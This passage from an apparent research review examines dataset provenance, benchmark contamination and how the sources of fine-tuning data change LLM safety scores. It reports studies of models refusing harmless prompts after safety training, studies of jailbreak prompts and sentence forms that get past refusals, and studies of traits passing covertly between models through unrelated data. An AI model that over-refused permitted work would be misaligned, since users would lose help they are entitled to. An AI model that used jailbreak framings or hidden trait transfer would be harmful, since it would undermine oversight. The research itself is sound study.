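The type of derivation indicates which parts of the parent dataset's distribution the child inherits. Direct inclusion copies both the prompts and the responses. In distillation, a stronger model writes new reasoning for the old questions, so the prompts stay the same but p(y|x) changes. In other cases, a model rewrites the questions or uses the old data as seeds for new pairs, which changes p(x) as well. Some documentation describes a dataset only as "based on" another. In those cases, the agents guessed the type from context or recorded direct inclusion by default, so the graph may overstate how much data was copied.

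A source can also enter the same dataset by two routes. Open-instruct-v1 includes both the Self-Instruct data and Alpaca, which has Self-Instruct as an ancestor. Li and colleagues measured a redundancy rate of 46.48% by counting exact matches of instruction, input and output. If a researcher splits such a dataset at random, copies of the same example can end up in both the training and test sets.

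Benchmark questions can enter a training dataset through the other datasets used to build it. Li and colleagues searched training datasets for exact copies of 4,406 problems from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics. They found 1,672 of them (37.95%) in Caco-1.3M, a training dataset for mathematical reasoning. The builders of Caco-1.3M had not included Omni-MATH itself, but they had used two datasets that took problems directly from it. DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset contains 3,502 of the 4,406 problems, and Big-Math-RL-Verified contains 2,554.

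Those two counts add up to 6,056, so at least 1,650 problems are in both parents. When one of these problems appears in Caco, a graph of datasets can't show which parent it came from. Each row would need a field naming its parent. The 37.95% is also a minimum, because a search for exact copies misses reworded problems. This percentage measures only how much of the benchmark is in the training data, and Li and colleagues did not test how much that overlap raises a model's score on Omni-MATH.

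The Caco case concerns mathematics, and there is less evidence about safety data. Li and colleagues found copied questions from five benchmarks, four of which test mathematics, science or coding. The fifth, TruthfulQA, covers common falsehoods and is the closest to safety. The training dataset UltraFeedback contains 811 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, but its builders took them directly from the benchmark rather than through an intermediate dataset.

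None of the five benchmarks consists of harmful requests. Röttger and colleagues found that safety datasets borrow heavily from each other, so harmful test prompts could reach training data by a similar route. The counts for mathematics can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Records for tests

A benchmark score depends on the questions and also on how someone runs and scores the test. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined how well builders document the running and scoring. They audited eight benchmarks of cybersecurity knowledge and analysis, using ten models. They write the score of a model m as a chain of steps:

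S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the set of questions, and P turns them into prompts. I generates the model's responses, E extracts and scores the answers, and A combines the scores into one number. The same steps produce the harmful-response rate H. The questions and prompt format determine the test distribution q(x), the generation settings affect m(y|x), and the scoring step corresponds to the judge j(x, y).

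Berriche and colleagues compared each benchmark's documentation with its released code on nine settings, such as the prompt template, the temperature and the treatment of unreadable answers. Of the 72 comparisons, the documentation and code matched in 28, the documentation did not specify the setting in 36, and the published materials contradicted each other in 8. Two teams can therefore run different tests under the same name if one follows the paper and the other runs the code.

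The paper for the CyberMetric benchmark specifies sampling at a temperature of 1.0, but the released script sets no temperature and in effect always picks the most likely token. The cybersecurity model Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with one configuration and 57.2% with the other. Berriche and colleagues attribute most of the difference to whether the model followed the required answer format, and little to what it knew.

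How unreadable answers were scored had an even larger effect on one task in CTI-Bench. Gemma-4 produced two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The original scoring ignored the other 998 and gave the model 100%, but counting them as wrong lowers its score to 0.2%.

Even the set of questions in a benchmark can be unclear. The SecBench paper reports 47,910 questions, but the benchmark's builders released 3,000. Berriche and colleagues used the 661 of those that are in English. The reported and released sizes matched for only three of the eight benchmarks.

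These benchmarks reward correct answers, so a technical fault usually lowers a model's score, but in a safety test the same fault could make the model look safe. For example, the released settings for RedSage-Bench stop generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its reasoning before giving any answer, so its answers were empty. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. If a benchmark of harmful requests used this setting, a judge would probably label the empty responses safe, and the model's harmful-response rate would fall close to zero.

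Berriche and colleagues did not examine how the questions were produced. A complete record for a synthetic benchmark would include the run settings and the seven fields for every question. Someone comparing two scores could then check whether the models were given the same questions under the same conditions.

### Recovering lost records

Researchers can recover part of a missing record from published documents, as they did in both audits of training data. Li and colleagues note that their method can't find sources that a dataset's builders forgot to mention or deliberately hid. The language models used to process the documents can also produce false connections, so each entry in the graph needs supporting evidence.

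Comparing datasets directly can reveal copying that their documentation leaves out, but a match does not show which dataset copied the other, or whether both took the example from a third. Release dates can rule out some of these possibilities. Searching for similar wording or meaning also finds rewritten examples, but it takes more computation and produces false matches. Short harmful requests are especially likely to match by coincidence, since two people could independently write "How do I pick a lock?"

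Sun and colleagues showed with a classifier that the style of a response can also help identify its source model, but such a classifier can only choose among the models it was trained to recognize.

Other fields are much harder to recover. Many different generator instructions could lead to the same prompt, so the prompt alone isn't enough to identify the one the source model received. Sun and colleagues found that a single response is only weak evidence of the sampling temperature. Examples rejected by a filter are not in the published dataset, so nobody can calculate the survival rates A(x) unless the builders kept the rejected examples or at least counted them.

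Recovered values are therefore less certain than recorded ones, and a dataset should mark which are which. The confidence levels in Li and colleagues' graph are one way to do this. Rows whose origin is still unknown can form a separate subset. Assigning them to the most likely pipeline instead may mix two distributions and make a real difference between pipelines look smaller than it is.

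## How does the source of ordinary instruction data change safety scores?

Training a chat model on ordinary questions and answers can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even when nothing in the data is harmful. The size of the change depends on who wrote the answers, which model is trained and how the test requests are worded. The experiments below all use fine-tuning, which here means further training a model that has already undergone instruction tuning and safety training.

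### Weaker refusals after harmless training

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models of that year, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on harmless datasets including Alpaca and Dolly. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Both models became more harmful on average. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on Alpaca, its rating rose in all 11 categories but by unequal amounts, so the measured increase in harm depends partly on a benchmark's mix of categories.

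Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The new training may overwrite weights that supported refusals, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Alternatively, helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training only for helpful answers makes the model more likely to comply.

Results on newer models are mixed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a substantial increase in harmfulness after one pass through Dolly. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness reached 0.300 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.224 for Qwen2.5-32B. By contrast, in *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found almost no change after training on a cleaned version of Alpaca. A guard classifier had flagged 0.6% of that dataset. On a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.13 on the benchmark AdvBench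 and 1.69 on HarmBench, and Qwen3-4B averaged 1.00 and 1.12.

These two results don't isolate the effect of the dataset. The Dolly experiment used a learning rate of 0.0005, ten times the rate in Schaffelder and Gatt's experiments, and larger updates can do more damage to safety whatever the data. The Alpaca result also doesn't show that fine-tuning on harmless data is safe in general, because Wang and colleagues considerably weakened the same models' safety with another dataset in which the guard classifier flagged nothing.

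The length of training also affects safety scores. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them after each of five epochs, or passes through the data. Harmful responses generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, ended with a higher average rate of harmful responses than it started with. The results also varied by dataset, and the choice of safety benchmark could change the conclusion.

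Some of the variation came from the judge. Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, have answers of a single letter or word, and models trained on them sometimes answered harmful requests the same way. The classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone cause harm. The format of the training responses therefore raised the measured harmful-response rate without making the models more dangerous.

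Harmless examples within one dataset also differ in their effect on safety. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) found that some small subsets of Alpaca and Dolly weakened Llama 2's refusals far more than random subsets of the same size. Lists, bullet points and mathematics questions were common in the damaging subsets. *DataShield* (2026) extended the finding to Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and identified harmless subsets that left models safer than before fine-tuning.

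A pipeline that favors lists or mathematics could produce a dataset that affects refusals more, even if every example passes a content filter. Tulu, for example, has a larger share of mathematics than SmolTalk. That difference alone does not predict which mixture is safer, because these formats may be correlated with whatever reduces safety without causing the reduction.

### The same questions with different answers

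In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) give the clearest test of how the response writer affects safety scores. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 14,624 question-answer pairs each from Dolly and Alpaca, using versions without safety-related questions, then repeated the training with answers that the same model had written itself. Because the questions stayed the same, the comparison isolates response shift. They measured harmfulness with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and a judge that labels whether the model fulfilled each one.

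For both datasets, fine-tuning on the model's own answers led to much lower harmfulness than fine-tuning on the original ones. With Dolly's questions, the model was slightly safer after one epoch than before fine-tuning, but slightly less safe by the end. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety comes mostly from the new content of the answers and only slightly from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

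The paper describes the original answers in both datasets as human-written, but GPT-3.5 wrote Alpaca's. Correcting this makes the result more informative, because it means that both sets of answers in the Alpaca comparison came from models. Labeling the data "synthetic" would not have distinguished the more damaging set from the less damaging one, so the record would have to name the source model.

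Some mathematics helps explain why a model's own answers change it so little. Let p(y|x) be the target model's distribution of responses and q(y|x) the response writer's. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to increase log p(y|x), and ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. For a given prompt, the average direction of the first update is

Σ q(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) = Σ [q(y|x) − p(y|x)] ∇log p(y|x)

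with both sums over all responses. The two sides are equal because Σ p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) is the same as the gradient of Σ p(y|x), and those probabilities always sum to 1. If the target model writes its own training answers by plain sampling, q equals p and the average update is zero. What remains is random variation from the finite sample, plus the effect of a lowered temperature or a filter. If somebody else writes the answers, the first update depends on exactly how their distribution differs from the target model's.

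The equation shows where the update comes from but not how it affects safety. For example, an update that makes the model start every reply with an answer would probably weaken its refusals.

Fraser and colleagues also repeated each training run with five random seeds to measure how much a score varies by chance. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, the share of fulfilled requests ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. If datasets from two source models lead to scores nine points apart, the difference may therefore be due to chance alone.

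### One source model or several

A dataset can also draw its responses from several models. Schaffelder and Gatt tested whether this affects safety, using answers to Dolly's questions that they had collected from twelve models in three size groups. For each group, the single-source dataset contained only the Llama model's answers, and the multi-source dataset mixed answers from all four models. A third kind of dataset used the original human answers.

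They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the human data and on both datasets from the small source models. They fine-tuned the larger Llama-3.1-70B on the human data and on all six synthetic datasets. Each run lasted three epochs.

The resulting models answered two sets of prompts. The direct set was RefusalBench, which has 886 harmful requests. The adversarial set combined 40 of those requests with each of 28 jailbreak prompts, texts written to get around safety training, for a total of 1,120 prompts. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored every response from 1 to 5, once for harmfulness and once for quality. A well-written refusal could get full marks for quality.

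The table gives the percentage of responses with a harmfulness score of 4 or 5.

| Target model | Training responses | Direct requests | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No fine-tuning | 1.3% | 38.0% |
| | Human | 47.2% | 54.5% |
| | Small source models, single | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| | Small source models, multi | 2.1% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No fine-tuning | 5.5% | 14.1% |
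| | Human | 23.7% | 48.4% |
| | Small source models, single | 7.7% | 64.1% |
| | Small source models, multi | 1.9% | 39.6% |
| | Medium source models, single | 5.9% | 21.9% |
| | Medium source models, multi | 4.5% | 28.8% |
| | Large source models, single | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| | Large source models, multi | 6.0% | 50.8% |

Every kind of fine-tuning raised the rate on adversarial prompts. Schaffelder and Gatt write that the rate exceeded 50% for five of the six models trained on human data or on data from small source models, but their figures show four.

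On direct requests, only the human data had a large effect. The 8B model's rate rose from 1.3% to 47.2% with human answers, but to at most 3.9% with synthetic ones. This fits Fraser and colleagues' result, because human answers were also the least predictable to the target models. Schaffelder and Gatt likewise suggest that the larger change in the output distribution may have caused the models to forget their safety training.

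The order changes on adversarial prompts, where the 8B model did worst after training on its own answers, at 66.3%, compared with 54.5% for human answers. Distance from the target model's usual text therefore does not fully explain the damage, because the model's own answers should then have done the least. In an evaluation with only direct requests, the dataset of the model's own answers would have looked nearly harmless to safety.

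### Shares and rates

Schaffelder and Gatt single out responses that score at least 4 for both harmfulness and quality, since clear instructions are usually more dangerous than garbled ones. About 39.4% of the 8B model's responses to adversarial prompts fell into this "danger zone". That figure pools four versions of the model, including one with no fine-tuning.

They also report each version's share of the danger-zone responses, which makes it possible to estimate a rate for each version. If all four versions answered the same number of prompts, a version's rate is its share × 4 × 39.4%.

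| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Share of danger-zone responses | Estimated danger-zone rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 22.2% | 35% |
| Human | 12.5% | 20% |
| Single source | 36.3% | 57% |
| Multiple sources | 28.9% | 46% |

The original model gave a harmful, well-written response to roughly 35% of the adversarial prompts. Training on synthetic data raised that rate, while training on human data lowered it. The model trained on human data often complied, but its answers were usually poor. For example, one response about stealing from an office was a list of 52 nearly identical items.

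For the 70B model, Schaffelder and Gatt compare only shares of the danger zone, which can be misleading because a model's share also depends on how many dangerous responses the other models give. The human-trained 70B model's share was 19.8%, 28.7% and 22.1% in the three size comparisons, even though the model and its responses were the same in all three.

The same problem affects a trend the paper describes. The multi-source share grows with the size of the source models, from 24.2% to 29.4% to 39.6%, and the paper concludes that dangerous outputs increase. But the harmful-response rate on the same prompts falls from 39.6% to 28.8% before it rises to 50.8%. Counting only high-quality responses doesn't show a steady increase either, since the multi-source models gave about 1.2, 1.0 and 1.8 times as many danger-zone responses as the human-trained model.

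Their broader conclusion still holds when the results are expressed as rates instead of shares. With small source models, the 70B model's rate on adversarial prompts was 24.6 percentage points lower for multi-source data than for single-source data. With medium source models it was 6.9 points higher, and with large ones 20.7 points higher. This is an interaction, since the direction of the effect depends on the size of the source models.

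Changing the random seed produced a nine-point range in the experiment by Fraser and colleagues, although they used a much smaller model and another benchmark. The two largest gaps here are well above nine points, but the 6.9-point gap and the 6.8-point advantage of multi-source data for the 8B model are smaller. The 1,120 prompts reuse the same 40 requests and 28 jailbreaks, so they provide less evidence than 1,120 independent prompts would.

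### Alternative explanations for the diversity effect

The single-source data always came from a Llama model, and the targets were Llama models too. In two cases, the source and target were the same model: Llama-3.1-8B with small-model data and Llama-3.1-70B with medium-model data. Switching to multi-source data therefore replaced three-quarters of the Llama answers with answers from other model families. The new answers differed in length, style and caution, and any of these differences could have changed the result.

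To isolate diversity, let r₁ to r₄ be the harmful-response rates after training on each of the four source models alone, and let r_mix be the rate after training on the mixture. The effect of mixing is

r_mix − (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)/4

Schaffelder and Gatt measured r_mix minus the rate for Llama alone. If answers from one of the large models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, weakened refusals badly and answers from the other three did not, the multi-source dataset would look dangerous because of that one model's answers, regardless of how diverse the dataset is. Training on each source model's answers separately would show whether this is the case, but would require three more runs per size group and target model.

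Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity from these other differences. They suggest that large models may each have consistent safety habits that conflict when mixed, giving the target model contradictory signals. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and most of the Dolly questions are ordinary, so a source model has few occasions to show its safety habits.

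The judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, is another possible source of error because it belongs to the targets' family and is itself one of the targets before fine-tuning. In a separate test with news summaries, Schaffelder and Gatt found that it strongly preferred its own summaries when choosing between two. When it rated summaries one at a time, as it did in the safety test, it scored its own only 0.02 points higher than other models' on the five-point scale. Bias toward Llama text therefore probably had little effect on the safety results.

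A more serious concern is that the same judge may be biased against human writing. It rated human summaries about 1.06 points below model-written ones. If it also marks down text that merely resembles human writing, it would underrate the quality of the human-trained models' responses and put too few of them in the danger zone. The human-trained 8B model's quality score on adversarial prompts was 1.76 points below the original model's, so a 1.06-point bias could account for much of the gap but not all of it. Schaffelder and Gatt had no human ratings to check the judge's scores against.

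The 70B model gave harmful responses to 64.1% of adversarial prompts after training on Llama-3.1-8B's harmless answers, compared with 21.9% after training on its own answers to the same questions. Among the comparisons in the table, this difference is especially hard to explain by the content of the answers. The 8B model was initially more vulnerable than the 70B model, which raises the possibility that training on harmless text can transfer a weakness from the model that wrote it.

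### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a target model can acquire a trait of the source model from data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, the source model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of random numbers. A filter removes every response that contains anything but numbers and separators. After training on the rest, the target model names cats as its favorite animal more often than before, although it has never seen the instruction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats and varies this experiment.

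The transferred trait may differ from the original. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures transfer with a matrix of the source model's traits against the target model's answers. For example, a source model that favors emerald may make the target more likely to name a related trait, which a test for emerald alone would miss.

Removing the effect from the data is difficult. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in many cases a preference still transferred after the source model's responses were paraphrased. The size of the transfer varied by model and trait. Training on data from a source model with no special preference also shifted the target's preferences, so experiments need such data as a control to distinguish transferred traits from side effects of fine-tuning.

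### The dispute over low-rank adaptation

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning results from a particular training method, low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model stores most of what it has learned in large matrices of weights. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA leaves an original matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction made from two much smaller matrices, B and A:

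W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B has r columns and A has r rows. The rank, r, limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its strength. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many, which is why it is popular with people who have limited computing power.

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences generated by a source model that favored wolves. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's answers about animals mentioned wolves. The figure was 1.0% after training at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32, 22.0% at rank 256 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect rose and fell similarly for other animals but peaked at different ranks, and there was no effect for dolphins. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

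One interpretation is that the target model can match the source model's numbers either by learning the number patterns directly or by adopting the preference that produced them, because numbers and preferences share some weights. At some ranks, LoRA seems to make the second more likely, for reasons that are still unknown.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The wolf-trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in 12.9% when the test had none.

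Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA may be an overstatement. Cloud and colleagues found their strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it uses LoRA. Nief and colleagues mainly tested preferences for animals, and a tendency to comply with harmful requests might behave differently. Even if the effect occurs only with LoRA, it would still matter because many commercial fine-tuning services use that method.

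Subliminal learning also only weakly supports the idea that the 8B model passed its vulnerability to the 70B model. Schaffelder and Gatt did use LoRA, at rank 16, but Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, the family both models belong to. Differences in the visible content of the answers could still be the cause.

Harmless data can weaken refusals even without LoRA, as Qi and colleagues found in Llama 2 after full fine-tuning. However, Fraser and colleagues and Schaffelder and Gatt used only LoRA to compare response writers, and full fine-tuning might change which source does the most damage.

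### Consequences for provenance records

If subliminal learning occurs widely, inspecting a dataset's content can't show that it is safe to train on. The number lists generated by the cat-loving model, for example, would pass any filter for harmful text. The source model and generator instruction in a dataset's record would then matter for safety, even when the data is only numbers. The parent dataset would matter too, since a trait might survive paraphrasing by a later builder.

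If the effect depends on LoRA, the same dataset could transfer a trait in one training run and not in another. Records of the data would then also need to include whether training used LoRA, at what rank, and with which system prompt. Safety testers would need that system prompt and the one used in deployment. A test without either prompt could miss most of a transferred trait, as the drop from 50.4% to 12.9% for wolves shows.

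## How does the source of safety training data change what a model refuses?

Safety training data pairs harmful requests with refusals, and often adds harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset from 2024, divides its harmful and harmless requests into direct and adversarial prompts, which makes four subsets. Direct prompts state plainly what the user wants, and adversarial prompts bury the request in a longer text, such as a role-play. The WildJailbreak paper compares models trained on some of the subsets without the others, and reports that all four helped to balance refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones.

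### Harmless prompts and difficult prompts

A model whose safety training data contains no harmless examples can learn to refuse many harmless requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer other questions about politics. They trained it on about 40,000 manipulative requests, each paired with a refusal that Qwen3-8B itself had written. Its refusal rate on new requests of this kind rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. The effect spread beyond politics, and the model's average harmful-response rate across three general benchmarks, including HarmBench, fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which only look dangerous, up from 2% before training.

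López-Ávila and colleagues also generated harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts. A request for a leaflet that frightens pensioners out of voting, for example, might be paired with a request for a leaflet on how to vote by post. In a separate comparison, they added 4,986 harmless counterparts to the training data. The model's refusal rate on unseen counterparts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while its rate on the matching harmful prompts fell less, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

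Training on as few as ten harmful examples can cause over-refusal. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on examples from the safety dataset R1-ACT. The model originally refused none of the harmless prompts in XSTest. After training on ten examples, all harmful, it refused 56.2%. After training on all 959 examples, which include harmless ones, it refused 18.8%. The two training sets differ in both size and composition, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

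A pipeline can also discard the harmful prompts that a model most needs to train on. When López-Ávila and colleagues had Qwen3-8B try once to refuse each prompt, it failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 8,009 of them (19.88%). Discarding those prompts would have left only the ones the model could already refuse. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions to refuse reduced the number of failures to 79.

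Lee and colleagues tested a stricter filter, taken from SafeChain's pipeline. The model answers each prompt five times without being told to refuse, and the prompt stays in the dataset only if all five responses are safe. If each response is safe with probability α, the prompt is kept with probability α⁵, which is 59% for a prompt the model handles safely nine times in ten and 3% for one it handles safely half the time. Lee and colleagues measured safety as the mean of three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, so lower is better. Qwen3-8B scored 19.6% before training and 21.3% after training on the filtered data. It scored 4.5% with their own method, which keeps more of the difficult prompts because it instructs the model to refuse.

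### The form of the sentence

A set of harmful prompts can cover many topics but use only one grammatical form. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 100 harmful commands in seven other sentence forms with the same meaning. They tested 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, trying each prompt ten times and counting an attack as successful if any attempt produced a harmful response.

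Every model was less safe on at least one other form of request than on commands. The gap between commands and the worst form ranged from 15 percentage points for Tulu-3 70B to 71 points for Apertus 8B. Larger models did not reliably do better, and in three of the eight families the larger model had the wider gap. The models' internal activations distinguished harmful from harmless requests about equally well in every form, with around 70% accuracy. The failure therefore seems to lie in the link between recognizing harm and refusing, rather than in the recognition itself.

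Klerings and colleagues trace much of this to the training data. They counted commands and questions in the last sentence of each English prompt in the open post-training datasets of Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3. Commands made up 59% to 87% of these sentences, depending on the dataset and training stage.

A count like this only shows a correlation, so they also trained new models, starting from the base model Llama-3.1-8B and using a tenth of Tulu's instruction data. One version had no safety examples. In the other two, safety examples made up 1% of the mixture; one used safety prompts written as commands, and the other used paraphrases of those prompts in various forms. The table gives attack success rates, with averages over all eight forms calculated from their results.

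| Safety prompts in training | Tested on commands | Tested on the worst form for the command-trained model | Average of eight forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 66% |
| Commands only | 0% | 85% | 41% |
| Mixed forms | 23% | 8% | 12% |

Mixing the forms greatly reduced the overall attack success rate while barely changing general ability. But a benchmark consisting only of commands would have wrongly ranked the command-trained model as safer, with an attack success rate of 0% compared with 23% for the model trained on the mixed data. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the mixed dataset had too few harmful commands to counteract the many harmless ones in the rest of the training data. They present the experiment as evidence about the cause rather than as a solution, since no dataset can cover every irrelevant pattern a model might associate with refusal.

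### Responses from the target model or another model

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that a model's own responses disturb it least. Let p(y|x) be the target model's distribution of responses before safety training, and α the probability that a response to x passes the safety filter. Keeping only the responses that pass gives the distribution p⁺(y|x) = p(y|x)/α. For any distribution r that contains only acceptable responses,

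KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The equation holds because p = αp⁺ for every acceptable response, so log(r/p) equals log(r/p⁺) − log α. Restricting the model to acceptable responses makes the total at least −log α, which is 0.05 if 95% of the model's responses are already acceptable and 3.0 if 5% are. The equation's other term is zero only when r matches the model's own distribution of acceptable responses, so responses from another source model usually add to the total. An instruction to refuse can also add to it, because the instruction changes which refusals the model writes.

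The equation describes the distance between the training data and the model, but that distance alone does not determine safety or reasoning ability. Lee and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B show that it can be only loosely related to them. SafeChain's responses come from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Reasoning ability here means the average score on four mathematics and science tests.

| Safety training of Qwen3-8B | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Harmful responses, StrongReject | Over-refusal, XSTest | Reasoning |
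|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.05% | 4.47% | 0.40% | 76.08% |
| SafeChain's responses | 41.20% | 38.95% | 1.20% | 78.68% |
| Its own responses | 9.14% | 0.32% | 1.20% | 78.42% |

Training on SafeChain's responses made this model much less safe but did not harm its reasoning. Training the smaller Qwen3-0.6B on the same responses lowered its average reasoning score from 44.95% to 39.86%. Both comparisons are again between whole pipelines, not just source models.

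Lee and colleagues made a closer comparison using two models of similar size from different families, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Each model wrote safety data after an instruction to refuse, and each was trained on the other's data. Qwen's data raised the DeepSeek model's safety average by 14.3 percentage points, compared with 8.0 points for the DeepSeek model's own data. The DeepSeek model's data lowered Qwen's reasoning average by 22.6 points, compared with 0.5 points for Qwen's own data. Data from another family could therefore teach refusal better than a model's own data, but it reduced reasoning in both models.

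Distance alone does not predict how much reasoning ability a model loses either. For Qwen3-1.7B, the safety dataset STAR-1 had a perplexity of 7.35, compared with 1.55 for the model's own safety data. Yet after training on STAR-1, the model's reasoning average was 65.02%, slightly above the original 64.87%. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, which may be too few to change the model much.

The format of a refusal can affect safety even when its source stays the same. Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the self-written refusals, leaving only the final answers. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the safety average worsened from 19.1% to 33.7%. For Qwen3-0.6B, it improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%, but the reasoning average fell by two points.

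The source of the harmless answers also affects over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless SafeChain prompts to their political refusals. Qwen3-8B refused 15.2% of XSTest prompts when trained with SafeChain's answers, but 5.2% when trained with its own answers to almost exactly the same prompts. Using its own answers also modestly increased harmful responses. The researchers checked only the model's own answers with a guard classifier, which may explain part of the difference.

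The training method can make a model over-refuse even when its teacher refuses much less. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to them. The teacher, Qwen3-8B, refused 17.5% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. A smaller Qwen model refused nearly all of them after training to match the teacher over whole responses, but not after training to match it one token at a time. Strauss and colleagues show that matching whole responses favors openings after which the two models already agree on how to continue.

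### Rewriting safety data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues changed the wording of three safety datasets but kept the content. They had s1.1-7B rewrite the reasoning and answers, then trained the same model on either the originals or the rewritten versions. Where a rewritten passage was too long or commented on the task itself, they kept the original. Both versions used the same prompts, so any difference in results comes from response shift.

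The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks and the average share of safe responses on three safety benchmarks. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% accuracy and 38.3% safe responses.

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original responses | Reasoning, rewritten responses | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
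| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost reasoning ability with little or no loss of safety. The larger model s1.1-32B showed the same pattern on DirectRefusal. Its reasoning average was 47.0% after training on the original version and 60.1% after training on the rewritten one.

Xie and colleagues attribute the recovery to the rewritten data being closer to the model's own text, but rewriting may also have made the data less repetitive. DirectRefusal uses a fixed, short piece of reasoning, and R1-ACT puts all its reasoning into the same three steps. The gain from rewriting was 30.2 points for DirectRefusal and 21.2 for R1-ACT, but only 3.4 for STAR-1, whose reasoning is more varied. Having a model from another family rewrite the data would help separate the two explanations, because it would reduce the repetition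 without bringing the text closer to the target model's own.

They also report that reasoning fell further when the distribution shift was larger, but they measured that shift by comparing the trained model's answers to mathematics problems with the original model's answers to the same problems. A model that has lost the ability to solve these problems will give different answers, so the two measurements are bound to be correlated. Measuring the distance between the safety data and the original model before training would provide better evidence.

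The test with a form of LoRA is also hard to interpret. Training on the rewritten data raised the share of safe responses to 98.7% without reducing the reasoning average. Training on the original data did not change the score on any of the three safety benchmarks. That run seems to have hardly changed the model's safety behavior, so it does not show how much the original data would have lowered the reasoning average if it had taught the model to refuse.

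### Correcting a model's unsafe answers

A model's own answers to harmful requests are not always safe. Fang and colleagues asked four models to invent harmful requests and answer them. Before mixing the results into ordinary training data, they used a guard classifier to find the unsafe answers, which they could then remove or replace with safe ones.

Llama 3's average harmful-response rate was 6.28% without safety data. Training on the model's unedited answers lowered it only to 5.91%. The rate fell to 4.99% when Fang and colleagues removed the unsafe answers, and to 0.58% when they replaced them. The replacement answers teach the model to refuse requests it would otherwise have answered, while most of the unedited answers repeat what it already does.

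OLMo2 was much safer to begin with, and revising the answers helped little. Its rate was 0.95% without safety data, 0.55% with unedited answers, 0.50% with revised answers and 0.60% with the developers' original safety data.

The value of an outside dataset also depended on the target model. AEGIS, a public safety dataset, cut Mistral's rate from 45.54% to 12.81%, slightly better than the 13.68% Mistral reached with its own revised data. The same dataset raised OLMo2's rate from 0.95% to 2.53%.

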